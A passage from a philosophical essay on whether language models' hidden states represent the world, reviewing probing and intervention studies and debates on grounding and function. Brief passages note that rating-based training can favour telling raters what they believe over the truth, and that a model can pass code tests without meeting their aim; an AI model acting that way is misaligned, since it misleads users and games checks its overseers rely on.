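Even without such interventions, there is evidence that a model can contain a structure and fail to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the grid experiment with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2. In one version, the walk began the model's own answer, and the model had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, a few formatting tokens later. The hidden states for the walk matched the grid about equally well in both versions, if anything slightly better in the second. But the models reliably chose a neighbouring word in the first version and struggled to do so in the second.

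## Whether a transformer uses the structure it contains

A transformer's hidden states can match a grid of words even when the network struggles to choose a neighbouring word. To find out whether such a match matters, we have to look at what the network does with it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets them out:

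- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform a task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Probes test whether a model's activations contain information, and interventions test whether the model uses it. Suppose an activation pattern carries information about parts of speech. If removing it makes the model worse at identifying verbs, the model was probably using that information. If the model only gets worse at telling dogs from horses, the pattern had some other function. One pattern can carry information about several properties, so Harding adds a control that an edit aimed at one property should leave probes for the others about as accurate as before.

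Yetman rejects the third criterion because misrepresentation needn't cause failure. A map of Toronto that gets the highways right and everything else wrong still works for a driver who stays on the highways. But Harding requires only that error be possible, and the map is in error whether or not anyone gets lost.

### Single states and relations

A single state could meet all three criteria without being part of a map-like structure. Williams therefore holds language models to Shea's first requirement for exploiting a resemblance, which is that their processing must be causally sensitive to *relations* between states, not only to each state by itself.

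Editing two hidden states together can show whether a later step compares them or reads only one. Suppose one state contains the number 3, another contains 5, and a later step computes the difference, 2. Adding 10 to both numbers leaves the result at 2, while adding 10 to only the second changes it. A step that reads only the second number would respond to both edits. Most experiments on transformers have edited one state at a time, so they can show that the network uses the state but not whether it compares that state with others.

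### Editing a board position

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. It never received a board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A probe could predict the state of each square from the network's hidden states, with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer.

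They then changed the hidden states until the probe's output for one square changed. They had to repeat the edit at successive layers because later layers partly undid it. If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, they compared the network's top ten predictions with those ten moves and counted the mistakes. Over 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, the average was 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 if the predictions hadn't changed. For 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

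The probe was itself a small neural network, so it might have computed the board state from information that the transformer never combined, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that simpler linear probes, which had failed when classifying discs as black or white, succeed when classifying them as "mine" or "yours". Accuracy at the best layer rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier method had, with 0.10 errors on average.

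These edits also show how the network can misrepresent. The code for the edited square does not match the game so far, and the network's predictions follow this false code.

However, each edit changes the state of one square, not the layout of the board. The network must take the layout into account somehow, because a legal move depends on discs in a line. But it could do this through fixed connections from the codes for particular squares to the units that detect legal moves, just as an alarm panel with a numbered light for each room works even if the lights aren't arranged like the rooms. Li and colleagues found that the probe's vectors for the squares formed a rough grid, but a more jumbled grid also appeared for an untrained network, and they left the grid's significance for future study.

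### One vector for many capitals

Williams's main evidence for sensitivity to relations is a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They gave language models prompts that named Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the network added a vector to the hidden state, which changed the word the state would produce from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers extracted this vector and added it to the states for other countries, China's state produced "Beijing" and Somalia's produced "Mogadishu".

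The edit often moved the right capital up the ranking without changing the answer. In 37% of cases it had no effect. It failed less often on some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

Each edit changes a single state, but one vector works for many countries, which is evidence about how the states are arranged. Suppose three countries are at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) in activation space, and their capitals are at (1, 5), (2, 5) and (3, 5). Adding (0, 5) takes every country to its capital. If we swapped the positions of two capitals, adding the same vector would give two wrong answers. So the network's success depends on a relation between the positions, even if the network never compares two of them.

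Williams also speculates that the network might compute the difference between its states for France and Paris and then apply this difference to Poland. That would use a relation directly, but the experiment doesn't show that the network does this.

### Moving a city to another country

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied hierarchies such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They computed a vector for each parent in a hierarchy, such as one for "part of Japan". Then, in a prompt like "Paris is part of", they subtracted the vector for France from the hidden state at "Paris" and added the vector for Germany. They counted the edit as a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France".

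They used only examples that the models already answered correctly. These are the success rates on examples shared by all four models:

| Model | Places | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63% | 14% | 69% | 75% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 12% | 64% | 52% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 55% | 19% | 46% | 52% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 55% | 12% | 25% | 46% | 12% |

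In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one edit changed Hank Aaron's sport from baseball to soccer, but another failed to change LeBron James's from basketball to tennis.

Sakata and colleagues also learned the mapping that produces these vectors in one domain and tested it in another. The mapping could often still identify the right parent, but edits based on it became much less effective, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. This is good evidence that a direction can be readable even if the network doesn't use it.

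The edits change one child's state, not the relations between levels of the hierarchy. If the network uses the hierarchy itself, moving Osaka to Germany should also make the model place Osaka in Europe. The success measure doesn't test this, since it only compares the old parent with the new one.

### Counting towards the end of a line

Anthropic's study of line breaks, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to showing that a network compares two quantities. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it adds up the tokens' lengths. The running count is a position on a curve in activation space, with different features active along different stretches, as different place cells are active in different parts of a maze. Attention heads then "twist"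 the curve to estimate how much room is left on the line.

A dial can illustrate why twisting might help. Suppose one pointer moves 3 degrees with each character, so that it is at 210 degrees after 70 characters, and a second pointer marks a line width of 80 characters at 240 degrees. Attention compares the pointers by their dot product, which for pointers of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is −0.5 after 40 characters and 0.87 after 70, and it reaches its maximum of 1 at 80, which is too late to prepare for a line break. If an attention head first turns the count pointer forward by 15 degrees, the maximum comes at 75 characters.

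The same turn works for every count and line width only because the characters are evenly spaced around the dial, so scrambling their positions would make the method fail. Adding ten characters to either the count or the width would change the comparison, but adding ten to both would not. So if the network works roughly like this, even editing only the count changes a relation that the network computes.

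Gurnee and colleagues support their account with interventions and with "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the counting. But *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing the directions that contained the count at layer 5 had little effect over the main range of line widths, and that errors grew only as the lines became wider. Perhaps the network had another way to keep count.

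The same work compared different ways of training the count. Training it towards an idealised helix gave an error of 7.3 characters, training it towards an evenly spaced straight line gave 8.4, and training on line-breaking itself gave 4.6. These methods change how all the counts are related, which editing one state doesn't do. The shape seems to matter a little, though the methods differed in more than shape.

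### A taxi with a bad map, or a lost taxi

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned journeys through Manhattan into lists of a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random walks. All three models almost always predicted a legal turn. The model trained on shortest routes usually found the shortest route between pairs of places it had not seen together in training.

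"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" argues that a model's legal predictions are weak evidence that it contains a map. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that chooses columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, though it contains no information about the board.

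They therefore devised stricter tests. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, every continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so a model passes the *compression* test if it treats the two routes alike. If the routes end at different places, some continuations are legal after only one of them, and the *distinction* test checks whether the model identifies them. Even the random-walk model passed the compression test only half the time.

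They also drew a street map to fit the routes the random-walk model produced. It contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and others that had to pass over neighbouring streets. When they added random errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the map was much better, so the model's errors weren't just random.

Detours also led the models to produce invalid routes. When the experimenters forced the shortest-route model to take its least likely legal turn 1% of the time, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. With 10% of turns forced, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model was much more robust, and still produced valid routes about half the time with 75% of turns forced.

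These results could mean that the network contains no map, that it contains a bad one, or that it has a good map but still makes navigation errors. These possibilities are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found a code for nearly every intersection. They tested these codes by "teleporting" the taxi. When it was one move from its destination, they replaced the code for its position with the code for another intersection, from which a different move would reach the same destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the right move for the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they used codes for random intersections.

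They also inserted the code for an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's code grew most. For 76.6% of the streets tested, it was the intersection that the street leads to. A separate code for the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass, steered the taxi towards the destination.

The network produced illegal routes mainly because it lost track of the taxi's position. The codes for thousands of intersections share a small part of the activation space, so they interfere with one another. On long journeys, while the destination was still far away, the code for the taxi's true position weakened and a wrong one could dominate. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct code, the share of legal routes rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the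 compression test, including the 94 that failed, the network encoded the correct position at the end of both routes.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already raised the related concern that some of the original tests required longer planning than the models' training had, so planning failures could look like faults in the map.

The other two models are different, as the following results show.

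| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression score (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction recall (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleporting usually works (Beckmann and colleagues) | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |

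The random-walk model has a good map but sometimes misapplies it. The models trained on shortest routes have at best a fragmentary map, though they have a working goal compass. So the quality of a network's routes doesn't prove whether it has a good map.

Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the random-walk model both matches the structure of Manhattan and exploits the match. The teleporting test only partly supports the second claim, because it changes a single state, the taxi's position. The street test is more relevant to relations, because it shows that one state leads to another as a street leads from one intersection to the next. A direct test would alter one of these links, so that going north from one intersection led to the wrong place, and check whether the routes changed to match. The codes also contain latitude and longitude (R² = 0.988), but Beckmann and colleagues say they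 haven't shown that the network uses this layout.

In 2025, Vafa and collaborators found that a model trained on orbits did not apply Newtonian mechanics when they adapted it to new tasks. This counts against the idea that the model represents forces, but not against every kind of representation. Kepler, for example, predicted where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit, without calculating any force.

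According to Beckmann and colleagues, the 2025 study also found that sequence models tend to group together states that allow the same next moves. The random-walk taxi model groups intersections in this way too, yet still distinguishes nearly all of them, so the grouping doesn't show that a model tracks only which moves are legal. The grouping even helps, because when the network confuses two intersections, the same turns are often legal at both.

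### Representations or many local rules

Yetman argues that representations drive at least some of what language models do. On his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. He treats these conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

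The main rival he considers is a look-up table, a stored list that pairs inputs with outputs and can't handle inputs that aren't on it. Li and colleagues trained a version of Othello-GPT after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. When they tested it on games with all four openings, only 0.02% of its top predictions were illegal.

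Yetman's other example is a study by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a language model 60 pairs of colour codes and names and then tested it on a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then reassigned the names while preserving the relations between the colours, so that memorised pairs would no longer help, and the score was 36%. When they shuffled the names at random, it fell to 13%.

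Yetman doesn't think behaviour like this is conclusive. He imagines Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. If she arrives, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road or taken every right turn. A rule like "turn right" works on unfamiliar streets, so ruling out a look-up table doesn't rule out a collection of simple rules. So Yetman relies on interventions such as the Othello edits.

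Othello-GPT seems to contain many such rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that short rules accurately described 913 of the 2,048 neurons they examined in one layer. A neuron might respond when one square is empty, the next contains an opponent's disc and the one after that contains the player's own. When they switched off the neurons for a particular pattern, the probability the network gave to a move fell by 0.057 if that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.031 if a different pattern did. Because the effect was incomplete, they infer that the network also has other ways of predicting moves.

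Nanda and colleagues also found signs of this. From about the middle of a game, the network often settles on the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can recover the whole board. Towards the end, more of the empty squares are legal moves, so the network may not need the whole board to predict them. But editing the board in the network's activations still changed its predictions late in the game, with only 0.11 mistakes on average.

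The rules that Singh and colleagues describe start from the states of squares. They would count against a represented board if they went straight from the list of past moves to the next move, because a board would then be unnecessary. A neuron that applies a rule to the states of squares is like a part of Ramsey's adding machine, because we can't explain how it detects a legal move unless its inputs stand for discs. The codes for the squares could therefore pass Ramsey's test as input-output representations, even if no one has shown that they form a map.

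Yetman's conditions don't settle that question, because they are too easy to meet. A gun's firing pin meets them, since it carries information about the trigger, the gun fires reliably because of it, and it helps cause the firing. Yetman could reply that the gun's behaviour isn't robust enough, but he says that robustness depends on the task and the environment, and he counts feature detectors as standard examples of representations. His argument against the view that language models only look things up is convincing, but someone who accepts Ramsey's objection to receptors will want evidence of a more specific job.

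### Checking a new study

Someone judging a new claim that a transformer represents something can ask these questions about the experiment:

1. Could the probe have done the work itself? A simple probe that succeeds on the trained network and fails on an untrained one is better evidence than a powerful probe.
2. Did the researchers change the state and get the specific output that the new content would predict? Almost any damage to a network can make its answers worse.
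3. Did random edits of the same size fail to produce that output, and did unrelated information survive the edit?
4. Did they change one state, or the relation between several? Moving two states together and then separately can show whether the network compares them.
5. If an edit had no effect, could the network have reached the same answer in another way?
6. Does the edit work on examples and in domains that the researchers didn't use to find the direction?
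7. When the model fails, is its structure missing, inaccurate, or accurate but misapplied? Restoring the correct state during a failure can help to tell these apart.

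## Whether the structure is about the world or about text

A network can use a map-like arrangement of city names that maps words rather than cities. Writers presumably mention neighbouring places together more often than distant ones, so hidden states that matched the patterns of word use would match the geography too. Similarly, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) suggests that "red" may occur with "orange" more often than with "green", in which case a network could learn the similarities among colours from how often their names occur together. Iwan Williams warns that hidden states may therefore match the world only because they match text, and that the match with text may be what explains the network's behaviour.

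### The octopus and the coconut

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of this worry in 2020. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It understands no English, but it is good at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and starts answering one of the speakers in the other's place. Its replies look sensible, yet it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the signal "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller asked whether a system trained only on text understands language, but Williams points out that the same challenge arises for the system's inner representations.

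Coelho Mollo and Millière answer with their own thought experiment. A brain implant records everything a person perceives and does from birth, and engineers train a network on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would link sights, sounds and movements very closely, but it would have no more direct contact with the world than the octopus has. Someone who thinks the octopus can't represent coconuts because it only receives records of how other people deal with them has to say the same of this network, even if its recordings show people opening thousands of coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that having rich sensory data is different from having a state that is connected to its target.

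They also argue that an indirect connection can be enough. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. A language model is one more link in such a chain of reports. Williams sees a difficulty here, because people often use a word when the thing is absent, past or fictional, so the word's use is a poor guide to whether the thing is present. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) accepts the indirect connection as no different in kind from many of our own. The harder question, it says, is whether training can give a network functions that involve the world.

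### When "Warsaw" becomes false

Function also helps determine whether a system exploits a resemblance, because Shea's second requirement is that the matching relations outside the system matter to what it does. Williams calls this *success relevance*. Distances in a frog's activation space might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids make no difference to how well the frog does. To find out which resemblance a language model exploits, we therefore need to know what counts as success for it.

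If Poland moved its capital to Kraków but most people kept writing that it was Warsaw, a model that wasn't retrained would still answer "Warsaw". That answer would be a failure if the model's task were to name the capital, but as good as before if its task were to predict the most likely next word.

Williams suggests choosing between these tasks by looking at what made the system behave as it does. For instance, a frog that snaps up a drifting speck has failed, because the habit survived by getting frogs nutritious flies. For a language model, the comparable history is its training.

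Next-token training compares a model's prediction only with the word that actually comes next, so a false sentence in the training text counts as much as a true one. By this standard, "Warsaw" is still a success.

Many developers then train the model on human ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers by criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their preferences. Its scores guide further changes to the language model. Williams argues that an answer's meaning, including whether it is true, now helps to cause the model's later behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly conclude that the model's immediate function is still to predict tokens, but that it acquires the further function of producing true statements and misrepresents when it produces a false one.

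### Whether raters reward truth

This step is less secure than it looks. A frog gets no nourishment from a speck, however much it resembles a fly, so the frog's habit persists only if it catches real flies. A rater's approval, however, depends on what the rater believes. Raters who wrongly believe the answer is "Warsaw" will reward it and mark down the
 correct answer, "Kraków".

Suppose the raters hold the right belief about 90 of 100 questions and share a mistake about the other 10. A model that always gives the true answer wins approval 90 times, while one that always gives the answer the raters believe wins it 100 times. Approval usually goes with truth, but training for approval favours the second model whenever that model can tell what raters think. Looking up the answers reduces the raters' mistakes but rarely eliminates them.

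*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that states in a model trained only to predict the next token represent statistics of word use, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, not towards the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply text and feedback, and that those people can distort these truths.

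A defender could reply that raters believe Warsaw is the capital because it is, so the fact still explains the reward indirectly. But people also write "Warsaw" because it is the capital. If an indirect explanation is enough, next-token training also gives the model a function that involves the world, and the contrast between the two kinds of training largely disappears. The remaining difference is that developers tell raters to reward true answers, so a rater who approves a falsehood has made a mistake by the developers' standard, and next-token training has no equivalent of that mistake.

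*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes assigning functions without appealing to training history. A system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a component has the function of doing whatever it contributes to that, even if nobody knows about the component. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but forming the plates was still the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do what they used it for. Similarly, if people use a chatbot to look up facts, one of its hidden states can have the function of carrying information about Poland, whatever the chatbot's training rewarded.

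These proposals give different verdicts on the same answer:

| What counts as success | "Warsaw" after the move |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word of ordinary text | Success |
| Approval by raters who haven't heard the news | Success |
| Approval by raters who have | Failure |
| Giving correct facts to the people who use the system | Failure |

The last row is the natural standard for anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot will mislead its users. But meeting it doesn't show what the hidden states represent, because a network can meet any of these standards in more than one way. Williams gives the example of a model that has only learned to predict text and has to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer to fit the writer, or it might go straight from patterns in the text to the next word.

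### An experiment that separates the two matches

Williams proposes an experiment to test this. Researchers would rearrange a layer's activation space in two ways, once to match the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, and once to match word statistics more closely. They would then compare how much each change improved the model's performance. They could also weaken each match and compare the harm. For a model trained only to predict the next token, better performance means giving more probability to the words that people actually write. For a model trained on ratings, Williams would count true answers instead.

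The experiment is possible only where the two matches differ. Williams expects many such cases, since "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". If moving Australia's state towards the pattern for Canberra helped more than moving it towards the pattern for Sydney, that would be evidence for a real-world target.

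However, it would count only against a crude rival. A richer statistic that takes the preceding words into account would match the real capitals nearly everywhere. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the likely next word is "Canberra". At the extreme, we could define the rival as whatever arrangement best predicts the next word. A model that has only learned to predict words would then do best with that arrangement by definition, and the experiment could never favour the view that the structure is about the world. Researchers would therefore have to specify in advance which statistics they mean.

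### Moving cities on an inner map

The nearest attempt that Williams discusses is *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023), which used cities from 100 countries to study two fairly small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Neither model was trained on human ratings.

They first compared distances between countries on the globe with distances between the same countries' hidden states. Their measure was

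τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs,

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The average for GPT-Neo was about 0.2. If there are no ties, that means the two orderings agreed for 60% of pairs and disagreed for 40%. Chen and colleagues themselves call this part of the evidence inconclusive.

Probes did better. Chen and colleagues trained some of them to minimise the distance over the Earth's surface between the predicted and true locations, instead of errors in latitude and longitude, because 180° east and 180° west are the same line of longitude. The resulting map separated China and Japan, which the usual method had mixed together. Non-linear probes were more accurate than linear ones, contrary to what Gurnee and Tegmark found for larger models.

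Chen and colleagues then edited the hidden states in small steps, using the probe to choose the direction. One set of edits moved each city closer to its true location according to the probe, and another moved it further away. A separate classifier, which they had trained to read a city's country from the last layer, became more accurate after the first kind of edit and less accurate after the second. Random noise made no difference. When they moved Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer.

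That result is specific in a way that mere damage to the network wouldn't be. But the classifier isn't part of the language model, so the test that matters more is what GPT-Neo itself predicted after "is located in the country of". These are the effects of 80 steps of editing at layer 12:

| Change in GPT-Neo's prediction | Cities moved closer to their true location | Cities moved further away |
|---|---|---|
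| Share of correct answers | +0.0018 | −0.4959 |
| Share with the correct answer in the top five | +0.0035 | −0.6984 |
| Score of the correct answer | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

The gains were tiny but statistically significant over 100 repetitions, while the losses reduced accuracy almost to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already performing close to its best, so better coordinates could improve it only slightly.

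The method of editing may also explain part of the difference. With a probe trained on squared error, each step is proportional to the current error, so steps towards the target get smaller and steps away from it get larger. If each step changed the error by 5%, 80 steps towards the target would shrink an error of 1 degree to about 0.02 degrees, while 80 steps away would increase it to about 50 degrees. An edit that large could push a hidden state far outside its usual range and spoil the prediction for reasons unrelated to geography. Chen and colleagues report the random-noise control for the classifier but not for the model's own predictions.

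Williams makes two criticisms of Chen and colleagues. First, they counted true answers, but the models had only learned to predict text, so by Williams's account they should have measured how probable the answer is. Second, they tested only an edit meant to change the structure's match with geography. South American places are close together on the globe, and their names presumably also appear together in text, so moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires may have changed the match with word use too. To show that the model exploits the geography, they would have had to compare this edit with one that changed the match with word use.

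Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, later used probes and causal interventions with a synthetic dataset of object positions. Such data would suit Williams's comparison, because experimenters who write the sentences themselves can make "cup" and "lamp" occur together constantly while always placing the two objects at opposite ends of the room.

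### Whether the target has to be settled this way

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models represent the world because their internal states meet five conditions taken from the main theories of representation. The states carry information about the world, affect the output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. This is a good case that the states represent *something*, but a state that tracked only the use of words could also meet all five conditions, because it would carry information about the world and share the world's structure through the text. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world, and they leave open what exactly in the world the models represent.

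Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that language models exploit, in Shea's sense, their resemblance to the world, with or without training on human feedback. They use distances and offsets between vectors to draw inferences, and several studies found that models perform better the more closely their structure matches that of other languages or of databases of facts. Like Chen and colleagues' work, these studies don't show whether matching the world or matching the text is responsible for the better performance, because better models usually match both more closely.

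Søgaard also objects to making representation depend on ratings. Suppose a model is already so good that training on ratings leaves every weight unchanged. The models before and after training are identical, yet on this view only the second would refer to the world. Søgaard finds this absurd. Defenders of a historical view can accept it, since a perfect forgery of a banknote also differs from a real one only in its history. But the two models process every input in the same way, so each state does the same job in both. On a historical view, the states could differ only in content.

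History alone isn't enough either, as another of Søgaard's examples shows. Two models learn from the sentence "Benny slams the door", but one links "door" to "slams" and the other links it to "Benny". The first has learned something about doors that the second hasn't, even though their training data was the same.

In a 2026 post for The Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière restate their position as two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, and selection must have favoured it because it carries that information. They suggest that next-token training alone can sometimes be enough, though they are more tentative about this than about fine-tuning. The legal moves in a board game depend on the board, so a network that learns to predict the moves may come to track the board. This is plausible for Othello, but the facts constrain ordinary text about capitals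 much less, because writers make mistakes and follow fashions.

The two conditions are close to Dretske's, which a gun's firing pin meets. A commenter on the post similarly objects that engineers also select the internal states of simple industrial controllers for guiding behaviour successfully. So the conditions may help determine what a state is about, but Ramsey's challenge needs a separate answer.

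Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* instead considers what a language model represents *for its users*, as a city map does, and argues that norms of use determine what such a representation is about. Someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, which still represents Lisbon. The makers of a language model choose and filter its texts and train it towards answers they consider suitable, so Ruyant concludes that the model represents a class of appropriate texts, not the world. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction, though people can give its sentences real effects by adopting them. Ruyant's claim is about the whole model as a tool, so it is compatible with hidden states that represent Poland.

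### Models that take images, act and check results

Williams's argument is about text-only models, but the leading models of 2026 do much more than process text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding images doesn't settle whether a model represents the world, because a model that receives pixels could still represent only patterns of pixels. They add that attaching a language model to a robot doesn't change what the model's states are about if a separate system controls the robot's movements.

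They see a stronger case in models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on a combination of images, language, and the robot's position and movements. Some of these models' states persist because they help to choose actions that bring about a particular result. The strength of the case depends on the details of the training. A robot that only learns to imitate recorded movements is in much the same position as the network trained on brain-implant recordings. If a robot's reward instead depends on whether a cup ends up on the shelf, the cup matters to its success as flies matter to a frog's.

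In the Warsaw example, a model that can search the web might find the announcement about Kraków and answer correctly, even if its weights still favour "Warsaw". The success is then due to the model, the search engine and the retrieved page together, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the model, the temporary state of the whole system, or the loop of searching and answering. An experimenter could investigate by editing the model's state for Poland while leaving the retrieved page unchanged. If the answer stayed the same, the model was probably relying on the page.

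Developers also train models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests or proofs that a proof checker must accept. This avoids the problem with raters, because a false step in a proof fails the check even if every human reader would have approved it. Tests for code are less complete, and a model can get the reward with a program that passes them without doing what they were meant to ensure. In that case, training stabilises the model's success at passing the tests. Since the reward depends on code and proofs, it also gives us stronger reason to think a model represents what a program does than where Poland's government sits. Even for code, researchers would have to compare the two matches, because a network could produce working programs either by tracking what each line does to the computer's memory or by following patterns in how programmers write.

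## Whether hidden states can work without their target and register their own errors

Gładziejewski requires that a representation be able to guide its user while detached from its target, and that the user be able to detect errors in it. A map of Tokyo meets both conditions, because someone in Europe can use it to plan a route through the city, and can find out that it is wrong by getting lost there.

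### Out of contact with Paris

A single state can be out of causal contact with its target, as with a prediction of how a tiger's fur will feel. The whole system can also be out of contact, as when someone dreams of a tiger.

A text-only language model is always in the dreamer's position with respect to Paris. Texts about Paris shaped its weights, as surveys of Tokyo shaped the map, but what happens in Paris doesn't affect the network while it runs. A causal chain leads from Paris through a writer to the prompt, but this no more puts the model in contact with Paris than reading the map in Europe puts a person in contact with Tokyo. So any hidden state about Paris is detached from it in both senses.

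This makes the condition too easy to meet. Detachment was supposed to help distinguish a stand-in from a relay, but even a state that only registers the word "Paris" and makes "France" more likely would qualify. The result also depends on what the state is about. If its target is the word in the prompt and not the city, the state is in contact with its target.

A more demanding version would require the state to correspond to something that is also missing from the model's input, and later steps to use the state in place of the missing thing. The random-walk taxi network partly meets this requirement, because it tracks intersections that its list of turns doesn't include. But the turns already determine where the taxi is. A state about something that hasn't happened yet would be a clearer case.

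### A rhyme before its line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found such a state in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that produces one token at a time could write most of a line and look for a rhyme only at the end. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. (A feature here is a unit in a second network, which the researchers trained to reproduce the model's activity in pieces that are easier to interpret.)

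When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The word "like" disappeared along with "rabbit", so the planned word had influenced the words before it. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, a similar edit worked at the line break but not at other tokens.

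They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, so either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for example, they took the average hidden state near the end of first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for "sick", and added a multiple of the difference to the hidden state at a single token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

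Maar and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the second line leads up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in that last word. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the remaining text required a rhyme.

The planned word can't have caused the state at the line break, because the model hadn't produced it yet. That order alone is weak evidence that the state represents the word, since an alarm clock's wound spring also comes before the ringing it helps to cause. But the spring only supplies force, whereas the "rabbit" state changes which words lead up to the end of the line. The state also led to different lines in different poems, so it meets Ward's requirement that a representation that directs action not be tied to one piece of behaviour. It most resembles a cross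 on a map that marks where a walker wants to go.

The experiments don't show whether the model works out a line for each candidate, "rabbit" and "habit", the way a rat seems to try out routes before setting off. The two candidates may simply compete until the stronger one wins.

The absent target here is also the word "rabbit", not an actual rabbit, so the result doesn't show that the model can deal with absent things outside the text. And a state can make the word more likely without resembling anything. The rhyme experiments are therefore good evidence that a hidden state can work without its target present, but not that the state is a map of that target.

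### Training loss and outside feedback

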